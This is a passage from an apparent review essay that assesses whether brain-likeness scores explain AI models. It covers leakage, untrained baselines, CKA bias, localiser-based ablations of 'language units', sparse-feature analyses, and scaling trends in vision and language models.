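Feghhi and colleagues had worked out how a network with random weights can carry this information. Even when GPT-2's position embeddings are random, sentences at the same point in a passage receive similar embeddings, so their activations are similar too. The activations also reflect sentence length because the activation function's outputs are positive on average, so when researchers add up the activations of all the tokens, a longer sentence gives a larger total.

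An untrained transformer can therefore get a respectable brain score by encoding word count and position, so these datasets don't provide evidence that the transformer architecture makes a model's computations brain-like. This is also a reason to run the untrained control that Chen and colleagues left out for their organisational score, since position embeddings are the main input to that score.

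However, the effect of word position may partly reflect language processing. In the recordings of single sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier work interpreted this rise as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words will predict the rise whatever its cause. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate position from language processing that follows position. Their baselines leave open whether GPT2-XL captures something real about language in the brain, and show that these recordings are poorly suited to finding out.

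Two other problems affect the percentages. $\Omega$ becomes unstable when the language model explains almost nothing, as happened with the stories, so the "nearly 100%" in the bottom row means little. Small datasets also put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with 1,600 inputs overfits more easily than one with five.

### How far the criticism reaches

*Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) calls the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps. The reviewer's main worry was that readers would apply the criticism to the whole field. A spot check of papers from several major research groups found that they had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Hadidi and colleagues later did a more systematic count and found that only one of 28 language studies that used other recordings had shuffled its splits.

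The reviewer also pointed out that other studies have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, including one with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording. The datasets from the 2021 study are small and rather unusual. Two of them use short passages or isolated sentences, which give a language model little chance to benefit from context. All three analyses cover only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. These areas may be active at a steady level throughout a sentence, which leaves less variation for a language model to predict and might favour simple baselines.

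The review also found a small data leak in the preprint, which had standardised the model activations using all the data before setting aside the test set. The published version standardises them using only the training data and explicitly limits its conclusions to the three datasets. In the title, "Illusions of alignment", which "emerge" from fragile methods, became "Spurious alignment", which "can emerge" from them.

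Anyone assessing a published brain score therefore needs a description of the test split. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only one of them clearly said so.

### Training toward scrambled brain data

CKA needs no fitted map, so it avoids this kind of leak, but it can still be high for unrelated data. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, fine-tuned language models on the 627 sentences from the short-passage dataset. The models were trained both to predict the next word and to minimise $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ between their activations and the fMRI responses, which pushed them to arrange the sentences as the brain does. Rahbar pooled voxels across participants and compressed the responses to 128 dimensions.

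As negative controls, Rahbar trained other copies toward fMRI responses that had been shuffled across sentences, or toward random noise. The final score for every copy was its CKA with the real fMRI responses. For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the results were:

| What the model trained toward | CKA with the real fMRI responses |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.095 |
| Real fMRI responses | 0.337 |
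| Shuffled fMRI responses | 0.31 |
| Random noise | 0.31 |

The ceiling, estimated by comparing two halves of the participants, was about 0.54. Training more than tripled the model's brain-likeness score and brought it to 62% of that ceiling, but a model trained toward the wrong responses scored 92% as high as the one trained toward the right ones. Only 0.028 of the 0.242 that training added, or about 12%, depended on matching each sentence with its own brain response. An author who left out the bottom two rows could report the full increase without disclosing this.

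That small difference was statistically reliable over 20 training runs, and it was larger in two bigger models, at 0.068 and 0.064. So the models learned something specific to the brain data. However, Rahbar scored all the models on their training sentences, so the scores show how far training moved the models, not whether the resemblance extends to new sentences. The controls had also seen these sentences in training, but only the model trained on real responses could memorise the answers it was scored against. Its lead might therefore shrink on new text.

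Some of the similarity between unrelated targets is plain arithmetic. Rahbar compared the shuffled responses with the real ones directly, with no model involved, and got a CKA of 0.204. For a target with $k$ dimensions and $n$ sentences, the expected value is roughly

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{128}{627} \approx 0.204$$

This happens because the responses occupy $k$ out of $n$ possible directions. On average, a fraction $k/n$ of a random direction's squared length lies within any given set of $k$ directions. When variance is spread evenly over the dimensions, the CKA between two unrelated targets equals this average overlap. Rahbar found the same pattern at 32, 64 and 256 dimensions, where the shuffled targets scored 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409. A researcher who keeps more dimensions to preserve more of the brain signal therefore also raises the score that scrambled data would get. This is an example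 of CKA's upward bias with few stimuli, which the corrected version of CKA is meant to remove.

Subtracting 0.204 from a model's score would be wrong, however, because the $k/n$ baseline compares one target with another of the same construction and sets no minimum for models. The model trained only on text scored 0.095, less than half the baseline. One possible reason is that its activity was concentrated in a few directions, which leaves less room for chance overlap. Training toward any evenly spread target, real or scrambled, may spread the activity out and so raise the CKA with all such targets. Rahbar did not test this explanation. The ceiling also compares two targets, so it includes some chance overlap, and 62% of the ceiling is not 62% of the available brain signal.

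### Requiring every control at once

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined many controls into one pass-or-fail procedure called L-PACT. To pass, a model has to meet four conditions:

1. It predicts held-out brain recordings better than simple features do, and better than the best of a set of control models.
2. Its pattern of similarity to different brain sites resembles the pattern of similarity among the sites themselves.
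3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, mainly harms the prediction of brain signals related to that information.
4. Its score is high enough compared with the agreement between brain recordings.

The controls include random numbers that change as slowly as the brain signal, model activations shifted in time, and activations for text with the words in the wrong order. Jia tested six fairly small language models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, on three datasets recorded with electrodes or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. All 146 final comparisons failed, and in every one the controls could explain the model's apparent success.

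Jia also ran positive controls to check that the test could be passed. Simulated data with a planted signal met all four conditions. When Jia used one brain recording in place of the model and checked only the second condition, the recording met it in one dataset but not in another.

The result is weaker evidence than "0 out of 146" suggests. Only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were positive correlations to begin with, so in most cases the models had little predictive success for the controls to explain. One dataset supplied 134 of the 146 final comparisons. A model also had to beat the best of eight controls. Because the data are noisy, even a model slightly better than each control would often score below one of them by chance. Some controls also keep a lot of real information about language, since text in the wrong order still has the right vocabulary. Jia accepts that the controls may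 absorb some genuine language-related signal and describes the procedure as deliberately conservative. It is better suited to challenging a strong claim of brain-likeness than to showing that a model has nothing in common with the brain.

### Equal scores for trained and untrained vision models

Untrained networks are a useful control for vision models too. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trained network and an untrained copy that predict a brain region's response equally well also predict the same parts of that response.

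They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. For each region in the early and middle stages of visual processing, they split the repeated responses in half and predicted one half from the other. This identified the response dimensions, or patterns of activity across voxels, that recur reliably when a person sees the same picture again. Three dimensions accounted for 89% of the weight on average.

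The researchers then predicted the region's responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each reliable dimension the predictions could reproduce:

$$\text{coverage} = \lVert Q^\top u \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length 1 representing the dimension, and the columns of $Q$ span all the patterns that the predictions can form. Coverage is 1 if those patterns include the dimension and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. If the closest pattern is at an angle of 60 degrees to the dimension, coverage is 0.25. On average across the regions, another person's brain covered 96% of the leading dimension and 87% of the top ten, weighted by reliability.

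In 29 comparisons, a trained and an untrained version of the same network had prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other, so they would be tied on an ordinary brain score. In 23 of these comparisons, the gap in coverage between the two versions was larger than the gap in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained version had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

The single score did not even distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. The coverage results give some support to the idea that training makes vision models more brain-like, because the trained networks generally recovered more of what is reliable in the brain's response. But coverage only shows which dimensions a prediction can reach, not how accurately it predicts along each one. Nakamura and colleagues also do not interpret individual dimensions, so an evaluator can learn that a model misses one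 but not what kind of visual information is missing.

### Models trained on proteins

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) finds that a model's brain score depends heavily on what the model has learned, so flexible regression and high-dimensional activations are not enough to produce a good score. The study tested three transformers trained on protein sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters. These models learned by filling in missing items, as many text models do. When given the same English sentences as the text models, the protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model trained the same way scored 0.23.

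Parra also checked whether the high number of dimensions in the brain data could explain the text models' scores. Compressing the fMRI responses from about 200,000 dimensions to 50 made no reliable difference to the scores of intact models. The highest-scoring text model also resembled the brain data on corrected CKA and on a measure based on the distances between sentences. Removing position information from the models lowered their brain scores by as much as 0.4.

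The protein comparison is good evidence against the idea that any large transformer would score well, but it does less to rule out leakage. Parra divided 243 sentences from the same short-passage dataset into five parts for testing, but does not say whether sentences from one passage stayed together. If they did not, leakage could have helped the text models more than the protein model. Unlike the protein model, the text models have learned English, so they give similar activations to sentences about the same topic and can benefit from the similarity of neighbouring brain responses.

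Differences in how activations were extracted could explain the gap between the near-zero scores and the respectable scores of untrained language models. Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations for all the tokens in a sentence, which preserves information about its length, and gave the model the earlier sentences of the passage, which preserves information about its position. For models that learn by filling in gaps, Parra used a single summary token, which may carry much less of this information.

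A trained model has never had to work without position information, so removing it may disrupt everything the model does. Parra takes the effect of removing it as a sign that sentence structure matters for the match with the brain, but the effect could also come from this general disruption. Position was also one of the simple features that accounted for much of GPT2-XL's score.

CKA values can depend heavily on how the data are processed. Parra reports peak values between 0.61 and 0.87 for a text model not trained on brain data. Rahbar used recordings from the same dataset but got 0.095 for a different text model and put the ceiling at only 0.54. The two studies chose and compressed the voxels differently and used different versions of CKA.

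A more decisive experiment would repeat the protein comparison, holding out whole passages for testing and including position and word rate in the regression. Any advantage the text models kept would then be hard to attribute to timing or sentence length. The results from Oota and colleagues give some reason to expect such an advantage, since their text models still predicted the later language regions after letter counts and similar features were removed.

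## What brain-likeness can add to explaining a model

Suppose a score passed every one of these controls and really did measure resemblance to a brain. An evaluator would still need to know what it explains about the model. A good explanation should pass three tests:

1. Prediction: people can use it to say in advance how the model will behave on new inputs.
2. Location: it identifies the part of the model responsible for the behaviour.
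3. Intervention: when someone changes that part, the behaviour changes as expected, and changing a comparable part has less effect.

An evaluator who knows that a classifier recognises boats by the water around them can predict some of its mistakes. Suppose researchers also find the units that respond to water and disable them. If the classifier then stops answering "boat" for pictures of empty harbours, and disabling the same number of other units changes little, the explanation passes all three tests.

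Researchers have a better chance of explaining a model when they use comparisons with brains to pick out particular parts of it. A brain score for the whole model doesn't identify any part to locate or change. The score is also the same for every input, so evaluators can't use it to predict which photograph the model will get wrong. At most, it might predict average differences between models.

### Naming attention heads after brain networks

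In the first version of *A Unified Geometric Space Bridging AI Models and the Human Brain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) named each attention head that matched a brain network after the network it most resembled. Some heads are called "visual" and others "limbic". Limbic regions in people have a role in emotion and memory, so a reader might conclude that a limbic head retrieves memories.

Brain imaging researchers call this mistake "reverse inference", which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person was using a particular mental process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) says that the inference is not deductively valid but can provide some information, depending on how selectively the region responds to that process.

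Suppose 20% of imaging experiments involve retrieving memories, and a region is active in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Activity in the region then raises the chance that an experiment involved memory from 20% to only 33%. If the region were active in 5% of the other experiments, the chance would rise to 80%.

Few regions are that selective. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to The New York Times about an article that used activity in the insular cortex to claim that people literally love their iPhones. They said that such activity could reflect any of several psychological processes, and that studies of decision making link the region more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

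The inference is weaker still for an attention head. A scanner records activity in the brain region itself, but a head is linked to a brain network only by a graph with a similar shape. To conclude that a limbic head retrieves memories, one has to infer a similar job from the similar shape, and then infer memory in particular from the limbic network. The brain graphs also come from people at rest, who had no memory task. In the standard atlas, the limbic network consists of cortex near the front of the temporal lobe and above the eyes, and it leaves out the hippocampus, the structure best known for its role in memory.

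The results for DeiT3, the vision model trained on images with local alterations, show that a brain network's name reveals little about the function of the heads that match it. All of DeiT3's matching heads matched either the visual or the limbic network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's training favoured local, low-level information, which is very different from the memory retrieval associated with the limbic network.

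Researchers can still use a brain-based label to design an experiment. For example, they could disable the attention heads labelled limbic in a language model and check whether it recalls fewer facts than when they disable the same number of other heads in the same layers. Without such a result, the label only describes the shape of a graph and doesn't explain any of the model's behaviour.

### Coupling artificial neurons to brain networks

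An earlier study linked parts of models to brain networks through activity instead of graph shape. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, used BERT and three generations of Llama, a family of language models from Meta. They defined an artificial neuron as one output of a particular layer in each block of the model, which gave 9,216 neurons in BERT and 131,072 in each Llama model. The procedure had four steps:

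1. Give the model the transcript of a story that 59 people had heard in an fMRI scanner. Record each artificial neuron's activity over the story, and blur it in time to mimic the slow fMRI signal.
2. Find 64 time patterns that, in sparse combinations, reproduce the neurons' activity as closely as possible.
3. Assign each neuron to the pattern with the largest weight in its activity.
4. Use the 64 patterns to reconstruct the activity of every voxel, and check which of 17 standard brain networks each pattern goes with.

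The patterns captured about 50% of the variation in the Llama neurons' activity and 60% in BERT's. Most patterns were associated with several brain networks. For instance, one pattern in Llama 3 rose with activity in the language network and in networks that respond to important events, and fell when activity in part of the visual cortex rose.

So the coupling shows which groups of artificial neurons rise and fall in activity along with which brain networks during a story. This is more specific than a whole-model score, and it gives researchers groups of neurons to investigate. Sun and colleagues also conclude that more advanced models are organised in a more compact, brain-like way, but the evidence is thin. They correlated with one another the patterns that went with more activity in visual cortex and less in the language network. These correlations varied much less in Llama 3 (a standard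 deviation of 0.02) than in BERT (0.21), but Llama 3 had only three such patterns, so its figure is based on three correlations, compared with ten for BERT.

They also noticed that the neurons behind Llama 3's three patterns were concentrated in its deeper layers, and linked this to evidence that visual imagery belongs to a high level of language processing. That link comes close to reverse inference, because Llama 3 received only text, and activity in a listener's visual cortex can change for reasons other than imagery, such as attention.

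The study did not disable any neurons, so nobody knows whether a group coupled to the language network matters for the model's use of language. Both could simply be following the pace of the story. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one fMRI session and the same number of patterns for every model. They also do not describe testing the fit on a held-out part of the story.

### Finding a model's "language network"

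Neuroscience's experimental methods may have more to offer. The position of language regions varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find them with a functional localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. For language, a volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The language network consists of the regions that respond more to the sentences.

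AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this experiment on language models. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve non-words, taken from the localiser for people. For each unit in the output of every transformer block, they compared the size of its activations in the two conditions with Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sent}} - \bar{a}_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sent}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non}}/240}}$$

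Here $\bar{a}$ is the unit's average activation in a condition and $s^2$ is its variance. The units with the highest values form the model's "language network". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 131,072 units, the top 1% is 1,310 units.

The researchers then disabled these units by setting their activations to zero, and tested the model on two benchmarks of grammar and one of broader language understanding. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and averaged the results of three draws. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks for five of the models, and for all ten:

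| Model | Intact | Top 1% of language units disabled | Random 1% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Disabling the language units lowered scores by 28.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 for random units. Disabling even 0.125% of the units lowered scores by 12 points, compared with 0.3 for a random set of the same size. On one grammar benchmark, where the task is to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair and guessing would score 50%, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 85% to 51%. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated "fool" over and over with its language units disabled, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" with random units disabled.

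AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the language units predict brain activity better than random units do. They did in very small sets, such as 0.03% of the units. With 1% of the units, the advantage was not statistically significant in either of two fMRI datasets (p = 0.08 and p = 0.46), yet disabling the language units did twelve times as much damage as disabling random ones. Brain scores differed little between the two sets at that size, so the evidence that the language units matter to the model comes from disabling them.

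### Whether the damage is specific to language

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, worry that disabling a model's language units might damage it for reasons that aren't specific to language. Language models have a few outlier units with activations up to twenty times larger than those of others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to select these outliers, and models depend on them so heavily that merely rounding their values can ruin performance. Setting activations to zero also puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, because they are rarely zero in normal use.

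Random units are a weak control for this, because a random 1% will usually miss most of the outliers. Gemma-2B's score fell nine points in the random-unit control, perhaps because some draws included essential units.

The parallel with people is also incomplete. Patients with damage limited to the language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. Their experiment therefore cannot show that the units serve language alone.

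A later study that shares an author, Greta Tuckute, answers part of the objection. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they used 500 pairs of sentences to find the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then disabled those units and tested the model on 500 new pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they disabled random units.

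A check for outliers used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them as ungrammatical. If the method only picked units with unusually large activations, it would find the same units in different halves of these data. The overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. With the real labels, it was between 63% and 95%, depending on the point of grammar. Replacing the selected units' activations with their average instead of zero also did more damage than the same change to random units.

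This explanation does fairly well on all three tests, but not in every model. The average loss was 21 points in Gemma and under one point in DeepSeek. The points of grammar that recruited the most consistent units did not show larger losses, so a unit's reliable response to a kind of sentence is a poor guide to whether the model depends on it.

Researchers can also use the same data to reason from activity more safely. Henson (2006), a companion to Poldrack's paper, describes "forward inference", in which researchers use different patterns of activity to choose between competing theories. For example, a model might handle all grammatical agreement with shared units, or have separate ones for verbs ("the dogs bark"), determiners ("these dogs") and pronouns ("the girl saw herself"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the kinds of agreement shared 15–23% of their units with one another,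 and only 6–8% with other points of grammar. This favours at least some shared units, and they could conclude this without naming any unit after a brain region.

### Active units and important units

Localisers have been less successful outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed one for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compares ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They found specialised units in only four of ten models. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the other six, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 82% to 77% when they disabled the theory-of-mind units, but to 47% when they disabled random ones.

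Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, extended the test to 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters and added a comparison with the least active units. Disabling the theory-of-mind units did no more damage than disabling random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics benchmark, disabling the least active units did more damage than disabling those selected by the mathematics localiser. Disabling the mathematics units also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did. The team includes two researchers from the original study, so the negative result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

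*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) explains how this can happen. A unit can be very active without affecting the output much. To estimate the effect of a unit with activation $a$, researchers can multiply the activation by the slope of the model's error $L$:

$$L(0) - L(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If a unit has an activation of 10 and a slope of −0.001, disabling it raises the error by about 0.01. Disabling a unit with an activation of 0.5 and a slope of −2 raises the error by about 1, a hundred times as much. A localiser based on activation would select the first unit, even though the second has a larger effect on the error.

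Ranking units by their estimated effect still leaves some problems. The same study disabled language-selective units in 17 models that handle both Chinese and English. Disabling the Chinese units reliably hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed under another way of ranking units.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result for theory of mind. It tested 20 models with several sets of localiser stimuli and concluded that the theory-of-mind units generally contribute to a model's understanding of what speakers imply. The wider range of stimuli may explain some of the difference, since Jamaa and colleagues suspected that ten stories of each kind were too few. For now, an evaluator should use a localiser to find candidate units, then test those units in each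 model.

### Parts that are enough on their own

Disabling units can show that a model needs them, but not that they do the whole job. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can carry out a task without help from the rest of the model. To test one, they give the model a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". They replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is doing the work. The measure of success, called faithfulness, is

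$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when it receives only the altered sentence, and $m_C$ is its preference with the circuit intact and everything else altered. With values of 0.60, −0.50 and 0.45, the faithfulness is 0.86, just above the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues required.

They used this method to test an idea from neuroscience. In people, a single brain network appears to handle grammar and word meaning, with separate regions for reasoning. The researchers found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as agreement, and five were about its use, such as tracking which object is in which box. If the models were organised like the brain, the five form circuits should largely overlap. A typical pair of them shared only 15% of their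 connections, compared with 11% for a form circuit paired with a use circuit.

Another comparison gave a more brain-like result: circuits for linguistic form did better on one another's tasks than on tasks about the use of language. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have no single language network, but that separate circuits for form may share some mechanisms. So the "language network" that a localiser finds need not be one system, and the hypothesis from neuroscience was useful even though it was only partly right.

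Studies of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, give similarly mixed evidence. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a patient, for example with the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia or the fluent speech that makes little sense in Wernicke's aphasia. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target symptoms, and human experts agreed with the automatic classification of 90% of the answers. This shows that removing certain heads can produce aphasia-like symptoms, but because the researchers searched for those heads, it doesn't show that models tend to break down as brains do.

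*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds a less human pattern, in which the symptoms depend partly on which of a model's layers are damaged. Problems with meaning and grammar come from damage to earlier layers than problems with sounds and fluency do. The paper concludes that human aphasias reflect how the human brain happens to be organised and don't follow from the structure of language itself. An evaluator who assumed that a damaged model would fail like a patient with aphasia could therefore predict the wrong symptoms.

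### Which features drive the match

Researchers can also examine what produces a brain score. *Back to the Feature*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, criticises summarising a match with one number, because the number shows that a model and a brain are aligned but not how. It examines which dimensions of the model's activations produce the match, using recordings made from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to a story.

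Looking at the dimensions one by one turned out to be misleading. The same dimensions seemed to matter everywhere in the brain and at every moment, because a single dimension usually mixes several unrelated things. The study therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any given word:

$$z = f(W_e x + b), \qquad x \approx W_d z$$

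It then predicted the brain signal from these features with lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. The features that remained differed between a region in the temporal lobe and one in the frontal lobe, and between the time before a word started and the time after.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used a similar method and worked out what individual features represent. Eight people heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers fed the same sentences to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An average of 18 features per voxel, chosen from about 32,000, predicted the responses almost as well as the model's full activations did. One feature, which responds to descriptions of places such as a ditch or a dog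 park, was one of the predictors for 156 of the 160 voxels known to respond to how abstract a sentence is. The researchers also identified a previously unexplained group of voxels that respond to sentences about people.

Two of the features that often helped to predict brain activity tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. Sentence length is one of the incidental features that inflate brain scores, and here a reader could see it in the list. For voxels that respond to difficult sentences, a measure of how surprising the words were was enough to predict activity without the model's features.

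The autoencoder in this study orders features from general to detailed, with the general ones capturing most of the model's activity. The general features also predicted brain activity best, which Lepori and colleagues take as a sign that the match involves more than quirks of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) likewise finds that features related to meaning recover 94% of the best prediction of brain activity. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (ICML 2026) extends the approach by sorting features into those the model and brain share and those specific to one of them, much as Muzellec and Kar separated common units from unique ones.

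This work explains the brain score much better than it explains the model. The features predict brain responses to new sentences and show what those predictions depend on. To learn what the feature for places does in the model, researchers would have to switch it off and see how the model's answers change.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed about 1% of the parameters that six models use across languages, and the models' ability to predict brain activity fell sharply in nearly every case. That is not very surprising, since the damage also disrupted the models' representations in general. Removing parameters specific to one language is more informative, because the models still worked overall but became worse at predicting brain activity, mainly for people who speak that language. The experiment identifies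 the parameters that a brain score depends on, and an evaluator could test how the same damage affects the model's answers.

### Two black boxes

In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Brown University computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says, "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Pavlick was talking about using AI models to explain the brain, but the objection applies equally to using the brain to explain AI models. Calling an attention head limbic can't explain what the head computes if nobody knows what the limbic network computes.

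Pavlick thinks a theory of how a model works could become a candidate theory of how people do the same thing. Pavlick expects models to use some of the same tools as human cognition and some completely different ones. In the study of sparse features, Lepori, one of Pavlick's doctoral students, starts with the criticism that models are black boxes and presents readable features as a response.

Toneva proposes treating models as laboratory animals. If nobody knows a model's mechanisms, researchers can discover them by experiment, as they would in a mouse or a fruit fly. When a model matches the brain poorly, Toneva suggests training it further on brain recordings from people listening to stories. Such "brain-tuned" models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories.

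I think the reply succeeds because the two boxes are not equally closed.

A researcher can disable any unit of a model, run the same sentence again and then restore the unit. In people, evidence of this kind comes mainly from brain injuries and from magnetic stimulation, which affects a broad patch of tissue. Toneva wants to use experiments on models to understand the brain, and so judges them by how well the altered model predicts brain recordings. An evaluator can run the same experiments and look at the model's answers instead. The comparison with the brain then provides a good guess about which units to disable, but the experiment would count as evidence even if the guess had come from somewhere else.

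What an evaluator can say therefore depends on how far the work has gone:

| Evidence | Prediction | Location | Intervention | What an evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain score for a whole model | None for particular inputs | None | Nothing to change | "This model's activity predicts these brain recordings better than that model's does." |
| Component with a brain label | None until someone tests it | A component, but no behaviour linked to it | Not done | "This head's graph is most like the limbic network's, so we could test whether it matters for memory." |
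| Component tested by disabling it | Damage on new test items | Units that the behaviour depends on | Done, with random units for comparison | "Disabling these 1,310 units cuts this model's language score from 77 to 56. Disabling 1,310 random units cuts it to 76." |

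## Whether brain-likeness tracks performance, robustness or safety

A brain score that explains little about a model could still be worth reporting if it predicted something else that matters. Researchers have mostly compared brain scores with performance. But evaluators can measure accuracy directly, and usually more easily than brain-likeness, so a score that predicted only accuracy would add little. It would be more useful if it predicted properties that are hard to test, such as how a model handles unfamiliar inputs or whether it behaves safely.

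### Correlations with accuracy

The largest positive result comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which compares 630 models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received written captions of them. Across the 594 vision models, CKA with the brain data correlated at 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy. Across the 36 language models, it correlated at 0.89 with the score on a public leaderboard that combines several tests of reasoning and knowledge.

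A correlation of 0.53 would reduce the typical error in guessing a vision model's accuracy by only about 15%, whereas 0.89 would reduce the error for a language model by about 54%. However, the language models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and many come from the same few families. Larger models generally do better on leaderboards and may also get higher CKA for reasons unrelated to brains, so comparing models of equal size would be fairer. The paper mentions two such pairs, and both fit the trend. A further-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the original on both CKA and the leaderboard, while a further-trained version of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did worse than the original on both.

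Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation between their organisational score and ImageNet accuracy. It was 0.266 across 30 vision models, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They conclude that brain-likeness and performance are not "identical twins". But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.57, so the result is compatible both with no relationship and with the 0.53 from the larger study. Summing over heads could also mask a relationship, because it tends to lower the score for larger models, which are often more accurate.

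### Vision models that stop getting more brain-like

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that more accurate image classifiers better predicted Brain-Score's recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, the models explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above it, more accurate models predicted the responses less well.

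The same reversal appeared when they tested hundreds of public models on recordings from monkeys that had looked at different parts of natural scenes. EVA-02, a 2023 model that beats people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, matched IT cortex only as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 model, did. The trend lines follow the most brain-like models at each level of accuracy, so the average model may follow a different trend.

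Public models differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 models themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training pictures separately. They scored each model on four visual areas and on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. Their fitted curves are

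$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. According to these curves, increasing the computation a hundredfold, from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, raises the neural score from 0.44 to 0.46 and the behavioural score from 0.47 to 0.60. The neural score can never pass 0.48. The behavioural score approaches 1, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take around $10^{32}$ operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

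As these models improve, their internal activity eventually stops becoming more brain-like, but their mistakes keep becoming more like those of primates. Evaluators therefore can't infer one kind of likeness from the other.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* extended the work to eight datasets, including human fMRI and recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic fields. Brain scores levelled off in every type of recording. The average score across datasets rose with accuracy and then flattened, without the decline that Linsley and colleagues found.

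### Language models that outgrow the language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested eight language models of different sizes, each at 34 points from its random starting weights to the end of training on 300 billion tokens. At each point they measured how well the model predicted activity in people's language network, and they tested its formal and functional competence. The formal tests cover grammar and other rules of language, and the functional tests cover uses of language such as applying world knowledge and reasoning about social situations.

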